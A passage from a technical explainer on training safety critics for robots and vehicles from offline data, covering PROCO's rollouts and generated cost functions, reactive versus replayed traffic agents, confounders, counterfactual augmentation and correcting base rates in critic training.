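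PROCO also reduced the costs of three methods that limit the average cost, from 17.58 to 4.33, from 8.66 to 3.08 and from 3.37 to 2.95, but none of them became safe on average. When Xue and colleagues returned a tenth of the removed violations to the recordings, FISOR's cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. With all the violations restored, FISOR earned more reward but PROCO was safer.

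They checked the critic itself by comparing it with a FISOR critic trained on real violations. PROCO's critic almost never rated a state as feasible when the FISOR critic rated it as infeasible. This is more direct evidence than the policy results, but the FISOR critic was also learned, so its ratings don't establish which states were truly infeasible.

### Which parts of PROCO matter

Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment with individual parts removed or changed, using FISOR as the base method:

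| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No dynamics model | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No relabeling of the recordings | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No strictness in the cost function | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checks or revisions of the cost function | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No noise in the rollout actions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Model data used for all training | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The version without a dynamics model only relabels the recordings with the strict cost function, without generating any transitions. It still reduces FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is more than 90% of the total improvement. Adding the rollouts raises the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15, but a programmer who cannot train a good dynamics model could get much of the benefit from a strict cost function.

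The strict function lowers reward unnecessarily when the original constraint would have been enough. In HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, the policy had no violations with or without the strict function, but its reward was 0.48 with it and 0.81 without it.

The last row supports using generated data only for the safety critic, as PROCO does. Also using the data for the reward critic and the policy barely changed the cost but reduced the reward to about a third. An incorrect prediction near a hazard may make the safety critic too cautious, whereas it can make a reward critic assign a high value to a useless action.

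The choice of language model had a moderate effect. The average cost was 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

Longer rollouts were harmful in the tasks with hard-to-predict dynamics. The group averages below come from the individual task results.

| Rollout length | Average cost, all 17 tasks | 12 navigation tasks | 5 speed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
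| 2 steps | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 steps | 4.41 | 6.18 | 0.18 |

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamics model, which was more accurate in the speed tasks. In the navigation tasks, the poor model made the policy less safe, even though PROCO takes the worst prediction of five networks, which might be expected to make the policy more cautious when the model is inaccurate.

A single predicted step can still help identify states that are many steps from a violation. If a rollout from the last state of a recording ends in a flagged state, the recursion carries this information back along the recorded transitions, so the model only has to predict what happens after the recording ends.

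### How prediction errors add up

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO identifies every infeasible state if the true next state is always among the networks' predictions, infeasible states lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and γ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that PROCO follows every network's prediction at every step, which would produce about 9.8 million branches for five networks and ten steps. The implementation instead follows one randomly chosen network per step.

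A second theorem allows for errors. For an infeasible state, let t be the step at which the true average violation score is highest, and let δ be the model's error per step. K limits how much the average score can change when the distribution of states changes. The learned value is then at least

(1 − γᵗ) · g_min + γᵗ · E[g(sₜ)] − γᵗ · t · K · δ

where g_min is the score of a safe state and E[g(sₜ)] is the true average score at step t. The last term is the most that model error can subtract. At first it grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

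Suppose g is 0.5 for a violation and −0.5 otherwise, so that K = 1, and let δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. If the violation is certain to happen at step t, the theorem gives:

| Steps to the violation | Value without model error | Error term | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.01 |

At 3 or 10 steps the value is guaranteed to be positive, so the critic will classify the state as infeasible. At 20 steps the guarantee fails, even though the error per step is small. With δ = 0.1 it already fails at 5 steps. A strict cost function reduces t, which is the theoretical reason for using one.

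The figures in the table hold only if the δ of 0.02 is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Janner and colleagues measure the model's error this way in their theorems, but Xue and colleagues define δ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and then use it as if it were a total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so the error term could be as large as 0.29 at 3 steps and 0.90 at 10.

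### Predicting violations from safe data

The error δ in the theorem is averaged over the states the real machine would pass through on its way to the violation. Recordings without violations contain few of these states. PROCO's held-out test data come from the same safe recordings, so a low test error doesn't show that δ is low.

A model trained only on safe data can predict a violation if the dynamics stay the same up to the violation. For example, a model trained only on data from one side of a line on the road can predict a car crossing the line, or its first contact with a wall. But if the road's grip changes close to the obstacle, a model trained on data from farther away has no information about that change.

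If no recording includes the last 12 m of the earlier road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², all five networks will probably predict 5 m/s² there. They would then place the boundary for a car at 10 m/s at 10 m from the obstacle, although the car needs to start braking at 12.4 m. Taking the worst prediction doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. A cost function that flags everything within 3 m of the obstacle would be enough here, because it moves the learned boundary to 13 m. But if the car could brake at only 3 m/s² in the last 12 m, the true boundary would be at 14.8 m and the 3 m margin would be too small.

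Xue and colleagues started with recordings that contained many violations, then removed the unsafe data while keeping states with different degrees of feasibility. The remaining data can therefore still include states just before a violation, from which the model can learn how the robot moves there. The task is harder than in these experiments if operators always stop a machine well before the boundary, because the recorded states end farther from any violation and the model has to predict farther into unfamiliar states.

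### The theorem on loss of safety

Xue and colleagues also present a theorem that adding PROCO to a base method does not make the policy less safe by underestimating risk, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. They derive a narrower result, that for every recorded state, the feasibility value with PROCO is either positive or at least as high as without it. They argue that the generated data contain only violations, and adding a violation should not turn an "infeasible" rating into a "feasible" one.

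This concerns the critic's ratings of recorded states, not the resulting policy's violations. The policy also reaches states outside the recordings, and false alarms can affect which actions it chooses. If an inaccurate rollout makes gentle braking look dangerous, the policy may swerve instead. In the main experiment, adding PROCO to LSPC increased the cost from 2.19 to 5.86 in the hopping-robot task and from 0.00 to 2.08 in the walking task. Adding it to CAPS increased the cost in the walking task from 0.39 to 2.83.

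The proof also has a gap because it treats the fitted value as a quantile, whose sign does not change when one positive number replaces another. The uneven squared error instead produces an expectile, whose sign can also depend on how large the numbers are. With the setting of 0.9, the expectile of two numbers is 0.9 times the lower plus 0.1 times the higher. For −0.1 and 1 this is 0.01, but for −0.1 and 0.5 it is −0.04, so the rating changes from infeasible to feasible although the second number is positive in both cases.

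### The 100 unsafe samples

The claim that PROCO learns from safe data alone needs qualifying, because it also uses 100 unsafe samples per task. The dynamics model and the policy do not train on these samples, but the samples affect every label because they determine whether the program accepts the cost function. Other methods use far more unsafe samples, but each of these 100 is still a real violation that someone had to record. As with the tests of masks, a cost function that identifies all 100 correctly could still miss about 3% of violations.

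Removing the checks raised the average cost from 0.60 to 1.45, while one revision gave 1.35 and up to five gave 0.90. These figures do not separate the effects of the two checks, because the version without revisions also ignores the share of safe recordings that the function flags. A user with no recorded violations could still check that share, but the experiments do not show how well this would work alone.

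## When other agents react and when hidden causes shaped the data

An accurate model of a car's dynamics predicts what happens if the driver brakes, but not whether the driver will brake. In an altered traffic scene, the other drivers might have acted differently. Their recorded actions may also have had causes that no sensor detected. Either problem can make a label false even if every car's motion in the generated scene is physically possible.

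### Replaying a driver who would have braked

Suppose a recording shows a driver on an open road, and a programmer inserts a slower car 10 m ahead, as if it had just merged. The recorded driver closes the gap at 5 m/s. Log replay makes every other agent repeat its recorded motion, so the cars collide after 2 s and the merge gets the label 1.

A real driver would probably have braked. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the gap shrinks to 7.5 m before braking starts. Braking at 3 m/s², the driver loses another 5²/(2·3) ≈ 4.2 m of the gap before the closing speed reaches zero. About 3.3 m remains, so the correct label for this driver is 0.

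At the same braking rate, a driver who takes longer than (10 − 4.2)/5 ≈ 1.2 s to react would still hit the inserted car. The collision risk of the merge is therefore the share of drivers who react that late. If that share is 5%, the labels should average 0.05. Log replay always gives 1, and a simulator in which everyone reacts after 0.5 s always gives 0. The programmer can get closer to the right average by drawing reaction times and braking rates from a realistic distribution and storing every outcome, collision or not.

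Log replay can hide a collision, even though its assumption that nobody makes room may seem cautious. Suppose a driver is approaching a driveway at 15 m/s. When the driveway is 40 m away, another car merges ahead, and the driver brakes at 3 m/s² down to 10 m/s. The programmer deletes the merging car and inserts a delivery robot that rolls out from behind a parked truck and blocks the lane at the driveway from 2.2 s to 3.2 s after the braking starts. In the replay, the driver still brakes and takes 3.6 s to reach the driveway. The car is almost 4 m away when the robot leaves the lane, so the label is 0.

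But without the merging car, the driver would have had no reason to brake and would have reached the driveway after 2.7 s, with the robot in the way. The robot would have come into view only 7 m ahead, less than half a second away at 15 m/s. The safe label is false because the programmer deleted the merging car but kept the braking it caused.

### Log replay compared with simulated drivers

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reactions matter, using 2,636 test scenes built from recorded city traffic. In each, a self-driving car leaves its recorded path, for example by turning another way, changing lanes or slowing down. A planning program proposed the new paths. The researchers removed those that were physically impossible or caused too little conflict, then checked the rest by hand. The other vehicles either repeated their recorded motion for 8 seconds or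 followed one of six learned driver models.

With log replay, at least one vehicle collided with the self-driving car in 83.46% of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues selected scenes with conflicts, so this figure doesn't show how often log replay fails in general. But they also required that reasonable driving could avoid each conflict. If their checks were right, most of these collisions would be false labels for attentive drivers.

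The table compares the driver models. A collision counts only if the other vehicle was at fault, based on its position and heading. The last column shows how often a vehicle's acceleration exceeded the benchmark's feasibility limit.

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions per scene | Same, if the model also drives the self-driving car | Infeasible acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | – | 0.16% |
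| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 | 10.87% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.64% |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.01 | 10.25% |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 | 9.74% |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 | 3.23% |

All six models avoided many of the collisions, and the best avoided about 86%. Since the conflicts were supposed to be avoidable, the remaining collisions were probably caused mostly by errors in the driver models. Some of the avoided collisions are also doubtful. If a simulated driver escapes by braking harder than any car can, the safe label is false, so a programmer should check the accelerations in every near miss.

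The third column shows why the usual test of a driver model can mislead. SMART caused about 9 to 12 times as many collisions when the self-driving car moved independently as when SMART controlled every vehicle, including that car, and could coordinate them all. Matching the recordings more closely did not guarantee fewer collisions either. CTG's predicted positions were off by 1.94 m on average and MTR's by 2.55 m, but MTR caused far fewer collisions. A programmer who wants to insert a car into a scene should therefore test the driver model with a car it does not control.

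Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the models updated their plans. Updating more than once a second generally helped, because a simulated driver can respond to an unexpected movement only at the next update. In the merge example, a one-second update interval could use up most of the 1.2 s available to react. But very frequent updates let prediction errors accumulate, so some models did not benefit from them.

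Log replay works much better if the altered car stays close to what its driver originally did. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested one planning program in 8-second simulations with different kinds of traffic. Its car's collision rate was 1.53% with log replay, 1.45% with learned reactive drivers, and 2.33% with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the fact that the formula does not respond to vehicles in other directions. Rule-based reactions are therefore not necessarily better than a recording. But the planner was designed to avoid collisions, while a programmer who generates violations deliberately moves cars into each other's way, which is much more like the situation in ReactSim-Bench.

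Mixing replayed and reactive agents may also help. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared collisions in 6-second runs that used log replay, fully reactive traffic, or a mixture in which half of the agents followed the log. Fully reactive traffic reduced collisions by more than 23% in the first second. Over the whole run, its advantage shrank when the car updated its plan every 0.5 s, and the mixture gave the most robust results. The recorded agents kept the scene stable over longer periods, when the behavior of simulated agents tends to drift.

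Some rewards give a good reason to choose log replay. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving policy with a reward that refers to the recorded expert's path, which would no longer be a suitable reference if other drivers reacted to the policy's mistakes. This reason doesn't apply to a safety critic for collisions, because its labels depend on whether two vehicles touch, not on what an expert did.

Simulated reactions are hard to verify because no recording shows how other drivers would have reacted to a maneuver that never happened. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates driving videos, could compare the other vehicles' motion with the recording only for the original maneuvers. For five altered maneuvers (two lane changes, accelerating, slowing down and stopping), tested in 100 scenes per dataset, it had to rely on estimated collision rates and human ratings. People preferred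 the model's reactions to those of other models, but a believable reaction to a merge doesn't establish what share of real drivers would have reacted too late.

### Supervisors who stop the robot

An unaltered recording can also be misleading. Suppose a robot approaches a glass door 1,000 times under supervision and would hit it 100 times if left alone. The supervisor presses the stop button 300 times, which prevents 95 impacts and interrupts 205 harmless approaches. The robot still hits the door five times.

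If the recording lists only the robot's own commands, "drive forward" appears to have led to a stop just before the door in 300 cases. The estimated risk then depends on what the programmer does with them:

| Treatment of the 300 stops | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Label them safe | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% |
| Discard them | 5 of 700, or 0.7% |
| Label them as violations | 305 of 1,000, or 30.5% |
| True risk without a supervisor | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

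Discarding the stops barely helps because the supervisor intervened when the situation looked dangerous. Labeling them as violations is cautious, but the critic would then predict when the supervisor would stop the robot rather than when the robot would hit something. From the contact records alone, the true risk could be anywhere between 0.5% and 30.5%.

The programmer can avoid most of the damage by recording when each intervention happened, which command the robot proposed and which command it carried out. The executed stop is then an ordinary transition with a correct next state. The result of the proposed command is unknown, so that command should stay unlabeled until the programmer has estimated its result, for instance with a short model rollout like PROCO's, starting from the moment of the stop.

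A physical test can check these estimates. If the operators replace the glass with foam, the supervisor can let a random tenth of the dangerous-looking approaches continue. About 30 of the 300 would continue and about 10 of those would end in contact, so roughly a third of the stops were necessary. The selection has to be random because a supervisor who lets only the mildest cases continue will see very few impacts.

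The supervisor should also record the reason for each intervention. For example, they may stop the robot because a child outside the camera's view is running toward the door. A rollout from the recorded state would not include the child, so it would label the proposed command as safe even though the supervisor was right to intervene.

### Ice that the sensors missed

A confounder is a hidden cause that affects both an action and its result. Suppose drivers take a bend at 15 m/s on a dry road and at 5 m/s when they see ice. The sensors record the speed but not the ice.

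| Surface | Share of trips | Skid risk at 5 m/s | Skid risk at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 0% (no recorded trips) | 1% |
| Ice | 20% | 2% | 60% (no recorded trips) |

All the slow trips in the recording took place on ice, so 2% of them ended in a skid. All the fast trips took place on a dry road, and 1% skidded. A critic that receives only the speed will learn that driving fast is safer. If a robot always drove at 15 m/s, the true risk would be

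0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 60% = 12.8%

At a constant 5 m/s, the risk would be 0.2 · 2% = 0.4%. These are the interventional risks because they use the share of icy roads the robot will meet, not the share in the recording at each speed.

Every recorded transition in this example is real. In general, a driver's reason for an action doesn't harm a critic's labels if the state contains everything that influenced both the action and its result. Here the state omits the ice, which influenced both. This ice does more damage than the floor in the icy room, because the floor changed how a cart moved but not what anyone chose to do.

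Recording the road surface would let the critic learn separate risks for ice and dry roads, or average the two as in the calculation above. But it would not be enough to estimate the 60% risk of driving fast on ice, because drivers who noticed the ice did not drive fast. That estimate has to come from a friction equation, a test track or the few drivers who overlooked the ice.

If no sensor measures the hidden cause, it may be possible to infer it from the motion. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, tested this with a simulated cart that balances a pole under the gravity of five planets. Their network estimated a hidden factor from sequences of five steps, without being given the gravity. They then grouped the recordings by this factor and trained a policy for each group. These policies earned more reward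 under all five gravities than the general policies from competing methods. A car could similarly estimate grip from how quickly it slows down, though only after it has braked a little.

### A confounder in a medical simulation

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the wrong answer can look convincing. They simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A patient died if at least three of four vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home when all four were normal and every treatment had stopped. The simulated physician knew each patient's glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes, and usually chose the best treatment. Oberst and Sontag then removed glucose and diabetes from 1,000 recorded cases and trained a new treatment policy on the remaining variables.

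The new policy was worse than the physician's, but the standard methods for judging it from recordings rated it better. Training assumed, as a safeguard, that any action absent from the data leads to death, but this did not help because stopping treatment was common in the data. When the physician stopped treatment, glucose was usually normal too, so the learned model associated stopping with going home.

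Reconstructing individual cases revealed the error. The model predicted what would have happened to each patient under the new policy. In 10% of the recorded cases, the patient had died but the model predicted survival. In the example presented, the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The reconstructions showed which cases a person with access to the full medical records should check. They did not remove the confounder, since they came from the same flawed model and were just as optimistic on average.

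### Removing safety hints after collection

The person who collects the data can also introduce a cause that will be absent later. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, describe a clear case. They train a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to control a simulated household robot. The robot often completes its task dangerously, for example by touching an electrical outlet with wet hands or leaving a sink running. The method turns each violation into a pair of actions:

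1. Let the robot act until a rule in the simulator detects a violation.
2. Ask a second model which step was responsible and what the robot should have considered.
3. Restore the simulator to that step and let the robot choose again, with this advice as an additional input.
4. Delete the advice, and store the unsafe and the safe action with the same original input.
5. Train the robot's model to prefer the safe action.

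If the advice stayed in the input, the robot could learn to be careful only when given advice, which it doesn't get in normal use. But deleting the advice can create a new hidden cause. Suppose the advice mentions a hot stove that the robot cannot see and has no record of using. The safe action then depends on a fact missing from the stored input, so the robot cannot learn when to take it. Lee and colleagues therefore use another language model as a filter. It keeps a pair only if the original input justifies the safe action, the robot can carry out that action from the restored state, and the action resolves the hazard. In a manual review of 100 pairs, the filter's decisions matched the reviewers' 93% of the time.

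They trained on 475 pairs and tested on 32 other tasks. After training, the robot safely completed nine tasks (28.1%), up from one (3.1%). When trained only to imitate the safe actions, it safely completed seven, so most of the improvement did not depend on the contrast with the unsafe actions. In a variant with unfamiliar target objects, the share completed safely rose from 4.8% to 46.9%. The robot also completed fewer tasks overall, 59.4% instead of 65.6% in the main test. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of deleting the advice, although the results improved clearly only after the last stage of filtering.

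Restoring the exact state also helps a safety critic because both actions start from the same situation, including everything the sensors miss, so a hidden condition cannot explain why only one of them was safe. Exact restoration is rarely possible on real machines, and Lee and colleagues have not tested the method on one. They suggest that a human operator could intercept a dangerous command before the robot carries it out and pair it with a safe correction. Such pairs would show which action the operator preferred, but the outcome of the intercepted command would again be unknown.

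### One skid and two explanations

Even without confounders, recordings may not settle what would have happened in a particular episode under a different action. Suppose someone chose at random between soft and hard braking, and each led to a skid in 10% of cases. If the car braked softly and skidded in one episode, these rates don't determine whether it would also have skidded under hard braking.

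The answer is yes if a single icy patch causes both kinds of skid. But the two kinds might have independent causes, such as an oil film that makes the car skid only under soft braking and a faulty valve that locks the wheels only under hard braking. The table shows how often each combination would occur.

| The car would skid under | One icy patch | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both soft and hard braking | 10% | 1% |
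| Soft braking only | 0% | 9% |
| Hard braking only | 0% | 9% |
| Neither | 90% | 81% |

In both columns, each way of braking leads to a skid 10% of the time. A car can brake in only one way per episode, so no amount of such data can tell the columns apart. But of the cars that skid under soft braking, all would also have skidded under hard braking in the first column, and only one in ten (1% out of 10%) in the second. If the two causes could never occur together, none would have.

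The three steps of a counterfactual calculation, which Lu and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction, lead to a different answer under each explanation:

1. Abduction (inferring the noise): with one icy patch, the skid shows that the patch was there. With separate causes, it shows that there was oil but says nothing about the valve.
2. Action: hard braking replaces soft braking.
3. Prediction: the result is a certain skid in the first case and a 10% chance in the second.

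Ordinary model-based methods skip abduction and draw the noise from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve, while counterfactual augmentation uses the recorded episode to narrow down what the noise could have been (*Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey). This adds information about the episode, but the result also depends on a causal model that the data cannot confirm, as the skid example shows.

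### Averaging over all episodes

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, avoid the problem because they need only averages. They prove that these come out right over the full set of recorded episodes if the causal model matches the environment. In the skid example, 10% of the soft-braking episodes ended in a skid and 90% did not. The predicted risk of hard braking is then

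- 0.1 · 100% + 0.9 · 0% = 10% with one icy patch, and
- 0.1 · 10% + 0.9 · 10% = 10% with separate causes.

The models disagree about single episodes, but the disagreement cancels out.

Inferring the noise is still worthwhile if chance events are harder to model than the motion. Buesing and colleagues tested this in a puzzle in which an agent pushes three boxes onto targets, with most of the grid hidden at any moment. They gave their method the true rules of movement, so only the starting layouts had to be learned. A network that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, and the resulting estimates of a policy's performance were far off. When the network inferred the layouts from complete 50-step recordings, the estimates became accurate. Similarly, reusing the road conditions of recorded trips may be more reliable than generating new ones with a network.

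The method assumes that there are no additional confounders and that the inferred noise is accurate. Buesing and colleagues warn that an inference error could lead the method to attribute a bad outcome to the agent's action when the environment caused it. This error is dangerous for a safety critic. If the program attributes a skid to hard braking when the cause was ice, it will predict that soft braking would have been safe and store a false "safe" label.

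### Assumptions that settle the individual case

Oberst and Sontag do want answers about individual episodes, for reviewing patients' records, so they add an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose an episode had outcome i. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the recorded action and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative. A different outcome j is then impossible in the counterfactual if

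pᵢ′/pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′/pⱼ

The outcome can change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the skid example, the probabilities are the same under soft and hard braking, so both ratios are 1 and the episode would have ended in a skid under hard braking too. The assumption therefore gives the same answer as the single icy patch, whether or not such a patch existed.

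If hard braking raised the skid risk from 10% to 20%, every car that skidded under soft braking would still skid, and one in nine of the other 90% would now skid too, which adds the missing 10%. With more than two outcomes, counterfactual stability alone may leave several answers open. Oberst and Sontag use a mechanism that satisfies this condition, the Gumbel-Max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the largest sum. To answer a counterfactual question, the program draws random numbers that fit the recorded outcome and keeps them while it changes the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag point out that many other mechanisms would produce the same data, so the choice must rest on knowledge of the causes. Counterfactual stability is a reasonable assumption when the cause is one patch of ice, but it is wrong for an oil film and a faulty valve.

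Lu and colleagues reach a definite answer by assuming that the next state is a smooth function of the state, the action and a noise term, that the noise is independent of the state and action, and that more noise always moves the next state in the same direction. Suppose a car that braked softly needed 16 m to stop, more than in 90% of soft stops from that state. If more noise always means a longer stop, the noise in this episode was also higher than in 90% of cases. Hard braking would not have changed the noise, so the car would have needed more distance than in 90% of hard stops from that state. If the 90th percentile for hard stops is 12 m, the car would have stopped after 12 m.

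The proof doesn't require knowing the function or the distribution of the noise, since any choice that meets the conditions gives the same position in the distribution. Lu and colleagues call these conditions mild, and they may well be for stopping distances on roads with varying grip. But they exclude cases where oil decides the outcome of one kind of braking and a valve decides the outcome of the other, because no single number can then rank the episodes correctly for both. The conditions also restrict yes-or-no outcomes such as a skid. The outcome must change with every change in the noise, so the noise can have only two values. Both kinds of braking must then have the same skid rate, so the theorem could not cover rates of 10% and 20%.

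### Reusing only the noise of violations

A safety critic needs only the average risk, and the interventional probability is 10% under both explanations of the skid, so it doesn't matter which one is right. The answer for an individual case is useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a driver's hard braking was to blame for a crash.

The answer matters again if the programmer augments only the episodes that contain a violation, which is natural to try because violations are scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of soft braking, including 100 skids, and the programmer reuses their noise to generate examples of hard braking.

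| Noise reused from | Hard-braking risk with one icy patch | Hard-braking risk with separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 episodes | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 skids | 100% | 10% |
| The 900 episodes without a skid | 0% | 10% |

If one icy patch causes the skids, every reused skid contains the patch, so the critic learns that hard braking always leads to a skid. Each generated example describes its own episode correctly, but ice appears ten times too often in the collection. Using only violation-free episodes causes the opposite error, because it removes the ice entirely. If the causes are separate, neither selection distorts the result, but the programmer cannot tell from the data whether they are.

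Reconstructions of real crashes have the same weakness. In the merge example, the 5% of drivers who took longer than 1.2 s to react hit the inserted car. If such drivers make up 60% of those in a collection of crash reports, inserting the merging car into reconstructions that keep each driver's reaction time will produce a collision rate of 60%. Even if each reconstruction is accurate, that is twelve times the rate in ordinary traffic.

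The programmer can still generate extra examples from violations if weights restore the original proportions, as with forbidden regions chosen by outcome. If skids make up 10% of the recordings but half of the reused episodes, each example from a skid should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and each of the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. With one icy patch, the weighted risk of hard braking is then the correct 0.5 · 0.2 · 100% = 10%. Computing these weights requires a record of how many episodes ended without a violation, which a company that stores data only after an accident does not have.

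## Training the critic on recorded and generated data together

Suppose a company has a million recorded steps, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) lead to a violation. Raising violations to 30% of the training data requires adding about 427,000 generated ones, because (1,000 + 427,000)/(1,000,000 + 427,000) ≈ 0.30. The safety critic then trains on 427 generated violations for every real one, so nearly everything it learns about violations comes from the generator.

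### How much to add, and to which losses

No formula gives the right amount of generated data. The amount is easiest to control if the programmer stores recorded and generated samples separately and fills each training batch with a fixed share of each. *GAS* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) does something similar, drawing from a reshaped version of its dataset with probability ε and from the original otherwise. A cautious programmer would start with a small share of generated data, perhaps a tenth, and raise it only while predictions on held-out recordings improve. The ratios from the CoDA experiments are a poor guide because those agents were learning to earn reward.

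PROCO also keeps its rollouts separate from the recordings. The formula Xue and colleagues give for training Q adds the average error on the recordings to the average error on the rollouts, so the two sources count equally regardless of the number of rollouts.

| Part of the system | Train it on generated data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Yes | It lacks examples of violations |
| Reward critic and policy | Only if the data are very accurate | CoDA's swaps helped, but PROCO's rollouts reduced reward |
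| Dynamics model and learned cost function | No | They would learn from their own errors |
| Calibration and testing | No | Only recordings show how often violations really happen |

### Correcting the base rate

The base rate is the share of violations in the data. Raising it from 0.1% to 30% also raises the critic's output. For a critic that directly classifies steps by whether they lead to a violation, the correction uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

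real odds = critic's odds × (real base odds)/(training base odds)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of a violation in a given state are the base odds multiplied by how much more often that state occurs among violations than among safe steps. If the added data change only the base odds, dividing the resulting odds by the new base odds and multiplying by the old ones undoes the change.

In the example, the real base odds are 0.001/0.999 and the training base odds are 0.3/0.7, so the correction divides the critic's odds by about 428. An output of 50% has odds of 1, so the real odds are 1/428 and the real risk is about 0.23%.

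| Critic's output | Real risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 2.1% |
| 97.9% | about 10% |
| 99% | 19% |

The programmer can instead apply weights during training, counting each violation 0.001/0.3 ≈ 0.0033 times and each safe step 0.999/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times. The critic then outputs the real probability directly. The 428,000 violations still add variety, but together they count only as much as about 1,400 unweighted examples.

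Correcting the final output is not enough for a critic that uses the recursion. Suppose a crash requires two chance events in successive steps, each with a 10% probability, so the real undiscounted risk is 1%. If the added data raise both probabilities to 50%, the critic outputs 25%. The single-step correction divides the odds by 9, which gives 3.6%. To get 1%, the programmer has to weight the transitions at both steps during training.

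### When the correction fails

The odds formula is correct only if the violations in the training data have the same distribution of states and actions as real violations, and the same holds for safe steps. Augmentation often breaks this condition because each operation produces only certain kinds of violation. For example, swaps produce objects that are too close but not touching, and short rollouts produce violations near recorded states. Choosing forbidden regions by outcome also breaks the condition.

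Suppose half of the real violations in a warehouse happen at crossings and half in the aisles, but the generator produces violations only in the aisles.

| | Crossings | Aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Real violations among them | 500 | 500 |
| Generated violations | 0 | 427,000 |
| Real risk per step | 0.5% | 0.056% |
| Critic's output | 0.5% | 32% |
| Output after the correction | 0.0012% | 0.11% |

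The corrected risk is twice the true risk in the aisles and less than 1/400 of the true risk at the crossings. Crossings are nine times as dangerous as aisles, but the critic assigns them a much lower risk. The correction divides all odds by the same number, so it cannot change this ranking.

When the programmer has added only violations, as here, they can correct the critic's odds in each situation by multiplying them by the share of violations there that are real. This share is 500/427,500 in the aisles and 100% at the crossings, which gives the correct risks of 0.056% and 0.5%. Estimating this share for every kind of situation requires a fair number of real violations. A rougher method compares the critic's outputs with the violation rates in held-out recordings, separately for crossings and aisles.

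### When a ranking is enough

As with paired regions, a robot that always takes the least risky action only needs to rank actions correctly by risk, while one that compares the risk with a fixed limit or weighs it against reward needs a calibrated probability.

With the uncorrected critic from the first example, a threshold of 10% would reject every action with a real risk above about 0.026%. To allow real risks of up to 10%, the programmer would have to set the threshold at 97.9%. Small errors in the critic's output matter a lot near that threshold, because the real risk nearly doubles between outputs of 97.9% and 99%.

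### Recording where each sample came from

For every generated sample, the programmer should store the operation that produced it, the source recordings, the random seed, and the versions of the mask, dynamics model and cost function. If a mask later turns out to miss fast collisions, the programmer can delete every swap that relied on it and any rollouts that started from those swaps. Deleting samples doesn't remove their effect on a critic already trained on them, so the programmer also has to retrain the critic from scratch or from a version saved before the samples were added.

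Such records are easy to lose. Haroon and Fleming (2026) archived the records behind the tables in *Certified Safety Curation*, a study of how to select safe training data, but they lost the selected training set for one experiment and had to derive it again.

The programmer should set aside the test recordings before generating any data, because otherwise altered copies of them can end up in the training data.

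The critic's input should not include whether a sample was recorded or generated, since the critic could learn to associate generated samples with danger. It might still learn this from artifacts of the generator, such as an unnaturally clean laser scan. The risk is greatest when every generated trajectory contains a violation, as in PROCO. Adding harmless samples from the same generator makes these artifacts less predictive of violations, but the number added also affects the base rate of violations in the training data.

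### How one false label spreads

With this recursion, the critic learns from targets that include its own prediction for the next state (bootstrapping). The effect of a false collision therefore spreads to its predictions for earlier steps, just as the effect of a real one does.

Suppose all carts in a warehouse pass through a gate. For one state and action at the gate, the data contain nine recorded passages without a collision and one generated passage with a false collision. The predicted risk rises from 0 to about 0.1. Ten steps earlier, the error is still 0.09 with γ = 0.99, or 0.035 with γ = 0.9. The critic therefore overestimates the risk on every route to the gate, although the recordings from those routes are correct. If only half of the carts at an earlier junction go on to the gate, the error at that junction is halved.

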